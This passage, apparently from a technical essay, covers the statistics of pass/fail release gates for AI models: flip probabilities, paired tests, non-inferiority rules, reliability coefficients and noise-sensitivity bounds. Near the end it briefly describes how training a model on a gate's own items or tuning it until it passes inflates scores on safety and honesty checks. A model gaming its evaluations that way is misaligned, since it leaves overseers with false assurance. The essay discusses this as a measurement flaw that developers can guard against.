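| Answers only, on items where the candidate averages 0.868 | 8% |
| Answers only, on a harder set (average 0.858) | 36% |
| Answers only, on an easier set (average 0.878) | 0.6% |
| Answers only, averaged over all possible sets | 15% |

Rerunning a suite can therefore make a decision look more or less stable than it would be on new items. If the developer reran the easier set ten times, the candidate would probably pass every time, but it would still fail 11% of new sets of items.

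The even split between items and answers is only a rule of thumb, and some agents are far more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer tasks five times. It got full credit on 42 tasks in all five attempts, on two tasks in four attempts, and on six tasks in none, for an overall rate of 87.2%. Based on these counts, the rate should vary by about 1.3 points between reruns, but its standard error for 50 new tasks of the same kind is 4.7 points.

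If a gate required full credit on 85% of the tasks, this agent would need 43 out of 50. When rerun on the same tasks, it would fail only if it missed both of the uncertain ones, which would happen about 4% of the time, so two reruns would disagree about 8% of the time. If each run used a fresh draw of 50 tasks, two runs would disagree about 42% of the time.

### Where the normal approximation fails

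The normal approximation is accurate for the running example when the true pass rates are known. We can check this by multiplying the weighted score by 3,000, so that each passed task item is worth 5 points, each safety item 9 and each honesty item 6, and the candidate needs 2,550 points. The number of passes in each part follows a binomial distribution, and combining the three distributions gives a 0.89 chance of passing, the same as the approximation.

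The variance estimate is unreliable when a part of the suite is small and the candidate passes nearly everything in it. If the candidate passes all 100 safety items, the estimated variance of that part is 1 × 0 ÷ 100, which is zero, as if the safety score were known exactly. The bootstrap also gives zero, because resampling 100 passes always gives 100 passes.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, on small evaluations. They drew true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated evaluations for each, and counted how often a confidence interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

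For a single pass rate they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval asks which true rates are compatible with the measured one, and uses the variance that each of those rates would imply instead of the variance at the measured rate. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. After s passes and f failures, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval covers its middle 95%. There is also an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which never covers too little but is usually wider than it needs to be. For the safety part, the 95% intervals are:

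| Method | 94 of 100 items passed | 100 of 100 items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.893 to 0.987 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Wilson | 0.875 to 0.972 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.874 to 0.978 | 0.964 to 1.000 |
| Bayesian | 0.875 to 0.972 | 0.964 to 1.000 |

The Bayesian method also works for a weighted score. The developer draws a pass rate for each part from its beta distribution, simulates new item results at those rates, and checks whether their weighted score reaches the cutoff. After many such simulations, the share that pass estimates the chance that the candidate would pass if the evaluation were repeated.

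With 246, 94 and 88 passes, this chance is about 74%, compared with 81% from the formula with √2. Most of the gap comes from the starting assumption that all pass rates are equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary pass and one failure to each part, which lowers the centre of the weighted score by 0.005, more than a quarter of the margin. Bowyer and colleagues prefer this neutral assumption to one based on the developer's expectations, which would be hard to justify and could introduce bias. For a close decision, it makes sense to check whether the answer holds under other starting assumptions.

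How many items the normal approximation needs is partly a judgment call. Wang accepts it above about 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues give no threshold and argue that better methods are just as easy to apply and do no worse on large suites. They also warn against counting the items of the whole suite when its parts differ. A suite of 500 items can contain a safety part with only six failures, and the variance estimate for that part then depends on those six.

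### Statistical models that pool information across items and systems

Keller and colleagues compared three ways of estimating accuracy for 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). The first is the simple average, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of all the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. Their "regression-free" methods also average the scores, but they use repeated answers to each item and calculate the error separately for the fixed benchmark and for the wider population of items. The third, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each item, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution.

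On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different intervals. For the fixed benchmark, the simple average's intervals were much too wide because its standard error includes variation from sampling the items. For the wider population of items, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three. The mixed model's were the narrowest, and the regression-free method's were in between.

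The mixed model gains this precision by assuming more about the data. Keller and colleagues recommend it when it is well specified, and some of its assumptions can be checked. However, a narrower interval doesn't make a gate more stable if the gate still compares the plain weighted score with the cutoff, because that score varies as much as before from one set of items to the next. The flip probability falls only if the gate uses the model's estimate as its score, and then the developer has to fix the model in advance along with the weights.

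The mixed model can also separate variation between items from inconsistency on the same item. The tested systems averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the systems answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. With one answer per item and equal numbers of items, gates on the two tasks would be about equally noisy on new items, but the gate on the logic task would be noisier when the developer reran the same items.

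### Comparing a candidate with the current release

Many gates test whether the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, the version already in use. Some developers use the incumbent's last score as the cutoff, but that score is noisy too. If it was one standard error too high, an equally good candidate measured on fresh items would reach it only 16% of the time.

It is better to run both versions on the same items and look at the difference on each one. For models A and B,

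**variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B**

The covariance is positive because mostly the same items are hard for both versions. If the two versions' item scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ.

For pass/fail items, the developer only needs to count the items on which the two models' results differ. Within each part of the suite, let b be the share of items that the incumbent passes and the candidate fails, and c the share that the candidate passes and the incumbent fails. The variance of one item's difference is then b + c − (b − c)². Dividing this by the part's number of items, n, multiplying by its squared weight, W², and summing over the parts gives the variance of the difference in weighted score.

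Suppose the two versions in the running example are equally good but get different results on 30 task items, 4 safety items and 6 honesty items, with as many gains as losses. The standard error of the difference is then 0.012. It would be 0.021 if each version were tested on its own set of items.

Pairing, or running both versions on the same items, makes their comparison less noisy than running them on separate items, but not necessarily less noisy than comparing one version's score with a fixed cutoff. Wang found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score, because the second model adds its own answer noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that typical models have to differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing or averaging over several answers per item. Either technique alone reduces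 this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many items were needed for 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. An unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula in fact assumes pairing.) Even with the paired test, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few items for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the displayed size. In one of these, two models differed by 0.46 points on about 10,000 items. An approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact one gave 0.054, so the verdict of a gate with the usual threshold of 0.05 would have depended on which test it used.

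The exact test counts losses and gains among the changed items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a faster or compressed version of a model has lost accuracy. If the versions are equally good, each changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain. With 40 changed items, 26 or more losses would then occur by chance only 4% of the time. The test gives every item the same weight, so for a weighted gate the developer should instead use the standard error of the weighted difference, or bootstrap pairs of scores within each part.

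Kübler and colleagues ran an unmodified Llama model twice on about 25,000 items, and 1.3% of the results changed although the total score barely moved. The number of changed results is a poor criterion for detecting a loss of accuracy, because accuracy falls only to the extent that newly wrong answers outnumber newly correct ones. In one compressed version, 8.7% of the results changed with no loss of accuracy. In another, 9.0% changed and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which the test detected easily.

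A gate also needs a rule for unclear evidence. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules, each with a tolerance for how much worse the candidate may be. The point-estimate rule releases the candidate if the measured drop is within the tolerance. The "no detected harm" rule releases it unless the drop is significantly larger than the tolerance. The non-inferiority rule releases it only if the drop is significantly smaller than the tolerance.

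With a tolerance of 0.02, the standard error of 0.012 from the running example and tests at the 5% level, the rules behave as follows:

| Rule | Releases an equally good candidate | Flip probability | Releases a candidate that is 0.03 worse | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 95% | 9% | 20% | 32% |
| No detected harm | 99.9% | 0.1% | 79% | 33% |
| Non-inferiority | 51% | 50% | 0.7% | 1% |

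The "no detected harm" rule makes very stable decisions about good candidates, but it also releases most bad ones, and a noisier evaluation makes it even more lenient. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 512 items and a candidate just beyond the tolerance, it released the candidate 93% of the time, compared with 41% for the point-estimate rule and 3% for an exact non-inferiority test. The non-inferiority rule protects users, but with only 500 items it releases a candidate as good as the incumbent about half the time. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to small image classifiers, it kept the incumbent in every run because there was too little data. For a safety requirement, keeping the incumbent is probably the right way to fail, provided that the incumbent is acceptable.

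Some tools report a third outcome instead of forcing a yes or no. *noisecheck*, a small open-source program, has separate exit codes for "ship", "stop" and "cannot tell". The gate in *Exact on Paper* (2026), which checks whether shortcuts in running a model change its graded answers, can also return "inconclusive". It compares the share of changed items with the share that changes between copies of the unmodified model. In one check, a restarted copy of the unmodified model failed the gate. The normal amount of change was estimated from only two other copies, which happened to agree unusually well. *Exact on Paper* therefore recommends at least three copies.

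A developer can run this kind of check before using a gate for a real release. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two offline experiments that test whether the gate raises alarms when nothing has changed and how large a deterioration must be for the gate to catch it. False alarms were under control, but with the traffic available the gate could catch only large deteriorations.

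## What the reliability theory of sum scores says about pass/fail decisions

The flip probability describes one candidate. A developer who puts many candidates through the same gate may also want to know how many of those decisions would hold on an equivalent test. Exam designers have published methods for estimating this since the 1970s, based on classical test theory, which treats every test score as a true score plus an error.

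### True scores, errors and reliability

The theory starts from one equation:

**measured score = true score + error**

The error averages zero over repeated measurements of the same candidate, so it is uncorrelated with the true score. The errors in two separate measurements are also uncorrelated. The variance of the measured scores across a group of candidates is then the variance of their true scores plus the variance of the errors, and

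**reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of measured scores**

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It also equals the correlation between the group's scores on two equivalent tests, because the two sets of scores share only the true scores.

The running example has a standard error of 0.0147, or an error variance of 0.000216, which we assume for simplicity is the same for every candidate. If a developer uses the suite on a wide range of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the reliability is 0.01 ÷ 0.010216, or 0.98. For near-identical release candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, it is 0.0009 ÷ 0.001116, or 0.81. The reliability is lower for the second group because its true scores vary less, even though the suite and its error are the same.

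*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) reports that researchers on essay marking reached the same conclusion about their tests, that the dependability of scores depends on the design and the population, not on the instrument alone. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives an example in which short written answers take the place of test candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 answers, each against a checklist of ten claims, and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. The reliability of the answers' scores was 0.52 with either the judge's verdicts or error-free ones. In simulations with the same error rate, reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

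A developer who knows the reliability for a group, and the standard deviation of its measured scores, can recover the standard error:

**standard error = standard deviation of measured scores × √(1 − reliability)**

Both groups above give 0.0147. This conversion is worth doing whenever someone quotes a reliability, because decisions can be stable even when reliability is low. If all candidates' true scores lie around 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.005, then on 500 equally weighted items the standard error is about 0.008 and the reliability is only 0.3. The suite is nearly useless for ranking these candidates, but they are all about 16 standard errors above a cutoff of 0.85 and will pass every time.

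### Estimating reliability from a single run

The developer can't observe true scores, so the reliability has to come from the way measured scores vary together. One method is to give every candidate two equivalent tests and correlate the results. Another is to split one test into halves and correlate those. Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate, works from one run of the whole test. With n items,

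**α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total)**

Each variance is taken across candidates, after multiplying each item's score by its weight if the suite is weighted. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances and alpha would be zero. If candidates who pass one item tend to pass the others too, the variance of the total exceeds that sum and alpha rises. For pass/fail items, alpha is also called KR-20, which is the coefficient in Zhu's experiment.

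Alpha equals the reliability only if all items reflect the same ability equally strongly and their errors are uncorrelated. Correlated errors can make alpha too high, and items that reflect the ability unequally make it too low. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, considers unequal items the normal case for AI benchmarks, where a few items separate the best models and most no longer do. The chapter recommends McDonald's omega, which estimates from the data how strongly each item reflects the ability.

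When all candidates answer the same items, a harder set lowers everyone's score by a similar amount. This hardly affects the ranking, so alpha doesn't count it as error, but it does affect how many candidates pass a release gate with a fixed cutoff. *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) therefore uses a reliability coefficient whose error term includes differences in difficulty between sets of items. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model* (Lee, 2005) gives the same advice.

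The standard error of 0.0147 already includes these differences. If half of its variance came from item difficulty that all the candidates share, alpha for the near-identical candidates would be about 0.89 instead of 0.81. A developer who relied on the higher alpha would expect fewer reversals on a fresh set of items than would occur.

A high alpha also does not show what the items have in common. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might reliably measure how much of it was in the models' training data.

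### Lengthening a test

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is K times as long, from its present reliability r:

**new reliability = K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)**

The formula follows from the definition of reliability, because using K times as many items of the same kind divides the error variance by K and leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged. Doubling the suite to 1,000 items would raise the reliability for the near-identical candidates from 0.81 to 0.89, and 2,000 items would raise it to 0.94. The formula also explains how a total can be reliable when its individual items are not. In one of the AIMS Lab's simulations, a single answer had a reliability of about 0.09, but a hundred such answers together reach 0.91.

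The added items have to resemble the old ones, and their errors have to be new. An AI judge breaks the second condition if it favours some systems over others, because the same preference affects every item. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this matters. The study covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt setups each, and had AI judges score their answers from 0 to 5. With one judge, the reliability approaches a ceiling as the number of items grows:

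**ceiling = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance of the judges' preferences for particular systems)**

On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, the reliability ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included some deliberately weak or outdated ones, and 0.80 when Anand kept only the six current models. Adding items cannot raise reliability above this ceiling, but adding judges can. The ceiling also rose, to 0.986, when the judges picked the better of two answers instead of giving a score, although this estimate rests on only 11 systems. The pairwise format had its own bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

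### The reliability of a weighted total

A gate usually adds up parts that measure different things. If the errors in the parts are unrelated, the error variance of the total is the sum of the parts' error variances, each multiplied by its squared weight:

**reliability of the total = 1 − [sum over the parts of W² × variance of the part × (1 − reliability of the part)] ÷ variance of the total**

The developer can estimate each part's reliability separately and combine the results with this formula. This is better than calculating one alpha for all the items, which would treat honesty, safety and task items as measures of a single ability.

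The reliability of the total depends both on the reliabilities of the parts and on whether candidates that do well on one part do well on the others. If the candidates' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.04 in each part of the running example, the parts' reliabilities are 0.76 for task items, 0.74 for safety and 0.60 for honesty.

| How the candidates' true pass rates relate | Reliability of the weighted total |
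|---|---|
| All three parts rise and fall together | 0.88 |
| The three parts are unrelated | 0.74 |
| Task and safety have a correlation of −0.5, honesty is unrelated | 0.63 |

The last case could arise if training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often also made it refuse some ordinary work. Gains in one part would then offset losses in the other, so the weighted totals would be closer together and harder to tell apart at the gate. The standard error is the same in all three cases.

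### From reliability to disagreement between two tests

Suppose true scores and errors are both normally distributed, and the cutoff is the group's mean. If we measure every score from the cutoff, a positive score is a pass, and the two tests disagree about a candidate when one score is positive and the other is negative.

The correlation between the two scores is the reliability, r. Two normal variables with correlation r behave like the positions of a random point in a plane, measured along two lines that meet at an angle whose cosine is r. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Its two positions have opposite signs only if it falls into one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the lines. Together the wedges take up twice that angle out of a full circle of 2π, so

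**share of candidates with opposite decisions = arccos(r) ÷ π**

Decision consistency is one minus this share. The share of wrong decisions can be derived similarly. The correlation between a measured score and the true score is √r, so when the cutoff is at the mean, about arccos(√r) ÷ π of the candidates get the wrong decision.

Moving the cutoff away from the mean lowers the disagreement, because fewer candidates are then close to it. If the cutoff is h standard deviations of the measured scores away from the mean, the disagreement is roughly arccos(r)/π multiplied by e^(−h²/2). The exact values for the running example's standard error are:

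| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability | Opposite decisions, cutoff at the mean | Cutoff 1 standard deviation away | Cutoff 2 standard deviations away | Wrong decisions, cutoff at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 6.6% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.044 | 0.90 | 14.4% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.81 | 20.1% | 12.0% | 2.5% | 14.5% |

When reliability is 0.90 and the cutoff is at the mean, two tests give opposite decisions for one candidate in seven. The rate is one in five at 0.80 and one in four at 0.70, both common minimums for reliability. Reducing the disagreement to 5% requires a reliability of 0.988. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching that for the near-identical candidates would take a suite 19 times as long, with more than 9,000 items.

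The 20.1% in the last row is an average over candidates both near the cutoff and far from it. The candidate in the running example, with a margin of 0.018, also has a flip probability of 20%, but this is a coincidence.

*Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT* (Lathrop, 2015) reports a decision consistency of 0.833 and a decision accuracy of 0.879, both estimated with a more elaborate model, for a 46-item university test taken by more than 2,800 students. For a consistency of 0.833 and a cutoff at the mean, the two arccos formulas would give an accuracy of 0.88.

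### Kappa and the dependability index

If nearly everyone passes, two tests will agree about most candidates even if both are mostly noise. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write P for the decision consistency and C for the agreement that would occur by chance, given the share of candidates that pass:

**kappa = (P − C) ÷ (1 − C)**

For the near-identical candidates with the cutoff at the mean, P is 0.80, C is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. Moving the cutoff to two standard deviations below the mean raises P to 0.97 and C to 0.96, but lowers kappa to 0.43. The decisions are more stable, but less of that stability comes from the test. A developer who wants to know whether decisions will hold should look at P, and use kappa to judge whether the suite does better than a rule that passes almost everyone.

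Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that divides the error by source, offers a dependability index for a cutoff c. With m for the group's mean,

**index = [variance of true scores + (m − c)²] ÷ [variance of true scores + (m − c)² + error variance]**

The dependability index for a cutoff equals the ordinary dependability coefficient when the cutoff is at the mean, and rises as the cutoff moves away. For the near-identical candidates, it rises from 0.81 to 0.95 when the cutoff moves 0.06 from the mean. People can mistake the index for the probability of a correct decision because it lies between 0 and 1 and rises as decisions get safer. In Zhu's experiment with a pass mark of five claims out of ten, the judge's pass/fail decisions matched the error-free ones 93% of the time, but the index was 0.60. It was only 0.54 even for the error-free verdicts.

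### The Livingston–Lewis method

The arccos formula assumes normal distributions, but test scores often bunch towards the top of the scale. The most widely used alternative is the method in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993). It estimates decision consistency and decision accuracy from one administration of a test, and it works for weighted totals. Its inputs are the candidates' scores, the reliability, the lowest and highest possible scores, and the cutoff.

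1. Replace the real test with an imaginary one made of equally weighted pass/fail items that measures just as precisely. The number of items in it is the effective test length:

   **effective length = [(mean − lowest)(highest − mean) − reliability × variance] ÷ [variance × (1 − reliability)]**

2. Estimate how the true scores are distributed by fitting a four-parameter beta distribution, a flexible curve whose two ends and shape can all be adjusted.
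3. For each possible true score, use the binomial distribution to calculate the probability P of reaching the cutoff on the imaginary test.
4. Average P² + (1 − P)² over the fitted true scores. This is the decision consistency.
5. Average the probability of the correct decision over the same true scores, which means P for those above the cutoff and 1 − P for those below it. This is the decision accuracy.

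Finally, the original method adjusts the results so that the predicted share of passes matches the observed share. *LL.CA*, a free implementation for the statistics software R, switches to a simpler beta distribution with fixed ends when the second step produces an impossible curve, for instance one with true scores above 100%.

If the near-identical candidates from earlier have a mean of 0.868 and the cutoff is the usual 0.85, the effective length is (0.868 × 0.132 − 0.0009) ÷ 0.000216, or 526 items, close to the actual 500. With the simpler beta distribution, the decision consistency is about 83% and the accuracy about 88%. About 7% of the candidates fail with true scores above the cutoff, and 5% pass with true scores below it. The normal calculation gives almost the same consistency because the true scores are not very skewed.

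When Livingston and Lewis tested the method, most estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values. The choice of lowest and highest score changed the effective length but had little influence on the final estimates.

The binomial step treats the items as a sample from a larger population, so the method does not suit a gate whose listed items are themselves the requirement. Zhu applied a version of the method to error-free verdicts and got accuracies between 0.75 and 0.85, even though every decision on the listed claims was correct by construction. The accuracies were below 1 because the method includes uncertainty about what would happen if the checklist contained other claims.

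### How well the methods work

Wan and colleagues, at the University of Iowa, compared five ways of estimating decision consistency from one administration:

- the normal approximation, which takes the reliability as the correlation between two tests
- the Breyer–Lewis method, which splits the test into two comparable halves
- the Livingston–Lewis method
- a bootstrap that resamples each person's item scores within each part of the test
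- the compound multinomial method, which calculates by formula what the bootstrap simulates

The simulations used 1,000 examinees and tests that ranged from 25 short items and two essays to 200 short items and ten essays, with cutoffs at 50%, 65% and 80% of the maximum score. Simulating the data made it possible to work out the true consistency by drawing many pairs of tests. The simulations left out the Breyer–Lewis method because a sensible split of the test depends on the content of the items.

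The normal approximation and the Livingston–Lewis method were usually within 0.02 of the true consistency. The bootstrap and the compound multinomial method agreed almost perfectly with each other, but both overestimated consistency when the cutoff was near the mean. In one of the shortest tests, where the true consistency was 0.70, the first two methods each gave 0.71 and the other two gave 0.77. On the longest tests, the four methods never differed by more than about 0.01.

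The optimism arises because both methods use each person's measured score as if it were the true one. Measured scores are more spread out than true scores, so too many people appear to be safely away from the cutoff. The repair is to pull every score towards the group's mean before doing the calculation:

**adjusted score = mean + √reliability × (measured score − mean)**

The adjusted scores have the variance expected of the true scores. With this correction, the bootstrap and the compound multinomial method became slightly more accurate than the other two methods. A developer who bootstraps a set of candidates and averages the results should make the same correction.

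A longer test sometimes gave less consistent decisions. With a cutoff of 50%, consistency fell from 0.847 to 0.831 when the test grew from two essays to five, because the extra essays lowered the average score, bringing it closer to the cutoff. A release gate can also become less consistent if a developer adds hard items and keeps the old cutoff.

The real data came from the bar exam, which American law graduates take to be allowed to practise. It combined 200 multiple-choice questions with nine or ten essays. Wan and colleagues set a hypothetical cutoff at 65% of the maximum score. In the first of two jurisdictions the reliability was 0.866, and the estimates of decision consistency were:

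| Method | Decision consistency |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.847 |
| Livingston–Lewis | 0.846 |
| Breyer–Lewis | 0.866 |
| Bootstrap and compound multinomial | 0.867 |
| The same two after correction | 0.857 |

So about 15% of the examinees would get the opposite result on an equivalent exam. The arccos formula, which assumes a cutoff at the mean, predicts a consistency of 0.833 for this reliability. Adjusting for the actual cutoff, 0.41 standard deviations above the mean, gives 0.847, the same as the normal approximation. These estimates describe agreement between two hypothetical exams. When Wan and colleagues compared the actual exam with one hypothetical repeat, the bootstrap and the compound multinomial method gave 0.905, because only one of the two results contained simulated noise. The Livingston–Lewis estimate stayed at 0.846.

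All of these scores were roughly bell-shaped, and Wan and colleagues warn that the normal approximation and the Livingston–Lewis method may do worse when scores are strongly skewed. Scores on AI evaluations are likely to be skewed when most candidates score above 90%.

### Applying the theory to AI models

Exam designers have hundreds or thousands of examinees. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory* (Lee, 2008), for example, used data from 500 students for one test and about 4,000 for another. A developer may have only eight models, as in *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which reports an alpha of 0.56 across five tasks. Feldt's standard formula for the uncertainty of alpha gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so we learn almost nothing about the reliability from these data. The actual uncertainty is even larger, because the formula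 assumes eight independent cases and the paper counts only about five separate training lineages among its models.

The standard error does not have this problem, because the developer can estimate it from hundreds of item scores. In Anand's data, the uncertainty about the smallest detectable difference between two systems, which depends only on the errors, was about 7% of the estimate, compared with more than 100% for the variance between systems. It therefore makes sense to estimate the standard error and try several assumptions about the spread of the candidates. With the running example's standard error and the cutoff at the mean, 28% of candidates would get opposite decisions if true scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, 20% if it were 0.03, and 13% if it were 0.05.

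The choice of models matters as much as their number. Next year's law graduates will probably resemble this year's, but the models on a leaderboard are not a random sample of any population, and the next release candidates will be more alike than those models are. Across Anand's full set of systems, which went back to 2024, differences between systems accounted for 4% to 19% of the variance in the judges' scores, depending on the items. Among ten current frontier models, the share was 1.9% to 4.2% on three of the four item sets. A reliability calculated from a public leaderboard will therefore usually be too high for a gate that compares versions of one model. Release candidates may also score close to the cutoff, because a team that knows the cutoff can keep training until a version seems likely to pass.

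Where a developer does know the group well, this knowledge improves the judgment of a single candidate. Kelley's formula estimates the true score as

**estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (measured score − group mean)**

Suppose that earlier versions averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in their true scores, and a new version from the same series measures 0.868. Its estimated true score is then 0.863, and its chance of passing again on fresh items is 74%, compared with 81% when the earlier versions are ignored. The formula assumes that the new version belongs with the earlier ones, which is doubtful after a major change in training.

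Item selection can also inflate the reliability estimate. Anand built one item set by keeping the prompts on which systems differed most. This is a legitimate way to make a test more discriminating, but some of those differences were luck, so a coefficient computed from the same data used for selection will be too high. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) guards against this by selecting questionnaire items on one half of the runs and recalculating alpha on the other half, where the values stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so the check covers luck in the answers but not in the choice of models.

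A worse problem arises when developers train a model on the items or adjust it until it passes them. Suppose this raises a candidate's average on the existing 500 items to 0.868, while its true score on new items is 0.848. If the error variance splits evenly between items and answers, the candidate passes 96% of reruns on the old items and 45% of tests with new ones. If every candidate gained the same two points, alpha would not change, because the differences between candidates would stay the same. Under the theory, two tests are equivalent only if candidates have had no more chance to prepare for one than for the other, so a developer who wants to estimate decision consistency needs some items that nobody has used in training.

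## What the theorems on noise sensitivity prove about weighted gates

The calculations so far need estimates of a candidate's pass rates, or of how much a group of candidates varies. Theorems about weighted votes need neither, and they show that a small rate of random errors in the votes rarely changes the outcome, whatever the weights and the cutoff. These theorems come from the study of Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a list of yes/no inputs into a yes/no output. A weighted gate on pass/fail items is such a rule. But the best-known theorems assume that the candidate passes each item exactly half the time. Most release candidates pass far more often, so we need to check how much of the result still applies to them.

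### The gate as a weighted vote

The noise sensitivity of a yes/no function is the chance that its output changes when each input bit flips independently with a small probability e. A linear threshold function outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights, reaches a cutoff. Mathematicians also call it a weighted majority function or a halfspace.

They usually write the two values of a bit as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. A pass/fail score x then becomes 2x − 1, and because the weights add up to one, the gate passes a candidate if

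**w₁(2x₁ − 1) + w₂(2x₂ − 1) + … + wₙ(2xₙ − 1) ≥ 2c − 1**

The right-hand side is 0.70 at the usual cutoff of 0.85 and zero at a cutoff of 0.5. If the cutoff is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the gate is an ordinary majority vote.

The theorems assume fair input bits, meaning that each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. For a gate, this describes a candidate that guesses the answers to true/false questions. The noise is then like a grader who mistakenly reverses each verdict with probability e.

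### Peres's theorem

The first general result is due to Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*. They proved that the chance of a changed outcome is at most a constant times the fourth root of e, with the same constant for all weights, all cutoffs and any number of items. Peres (2004), in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, improved the fourth root to a square root and gave an explicit constant. For fair bits and any e up to one half,

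**chance that the outcome changes ≤ 2√e**

Halving this bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter of its value. The bound doesn't depend on the number of items, and the case of equal weights shows why. With n items, about ne of them flip. Some flips raise the total and others lower it, so the net shift is of the order of √(ne) items. The total varies by roughly √n items from one set of fair bits to the next. If the cutoff is in the middle, the chance that the total lands close enough to it for the shift to change the result is therefore about √(ne) ÷ √n, which is √e.

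That argument does not work for all weights, since one item might outweigh a hundred others. Peres's proof gets around this by sorting the items into random blocks. Leaving ties aside, and with the cutoff in the middle, it goes as follows:

1. Let m be 1/e, rounded down. Put each item into one of m blocks at random, so that it lands in any particular block with probability e. (If 1/e is not a whole number, a few items stay outside the blocks.) Flipping a whole block now has the same effect as flipping each item with probability e.
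2. Pick one block and compare its total with the total of everything else. If the block outweighs the rest, flipping it changes the outcome, and the sign of the block always agrees with the sign of the overall total. If the rest outweighs the block, flipping it changes nothing, and the two signs agree half the time, because the block is as likely to be positive as negative.
3. Call the chance of a changed outcome p. The block agrees with the overall result with probability p + (1 − p)/2 and disagrees with probability (1 − p)/2, a difference of exactly p.
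4. This holds for every block, so agreeing blocks outnumber disagreeing ones by mp on average.
5. The signs of the blocks are m independent coin tosses. Whichever way the overall result falls, the surplus of agreeing blocks can't exceed the gap between heads and tails, which averages no more than √m. So mp ≤ √m, and p is at most 1/√m, or about √e.

For a cutoff elsewhere, Peres adds an imaginary item whose weight equals the cutoff and which never flips. The constant of 2 allows for rounding and for exact ties, which Peres counts as a third outcome. A release gate has only two outcomes, and its developer could rule out ties without changing any decision by lowering the cutoff slightly, keeping it above the next lower possible score. The proof then gives a tighter bound, which is the average absolute difference between the numbers of heads and tails in m tosses, divided by m. This is about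 0.80√e when e is small.

### Equal weights

For equal weights and a cutoff in the middle, we can calculate the chance of a changed outcome instead of bounding it. Each bit keeps its value with probability 1 − e and reverses it with probability e, so the correlation between the old and new value is 1 − 2e. The old and new totals have the same correlation, and with many items both are close to normal. This is the same calculation as for two equivalent tests, with 1 − 2e in place of the reliability:

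**chance that the outcome changes → arccos(1 − 2e) ÷ π**

For small e this is about 0.64√e. Two sets of lecture notes, Minzer's *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021* and Bun's *Central Limit Theorem and Majority* (2022), derive it and call it Sheppard's formula, after an 1899 paper. A flip rate of 0.05 has the same effect as a reliability of 0.90.

| Flip rate e | Peres's bound, 2√e | Tighter bound for a gate without ties | Equal weights, many items |
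|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
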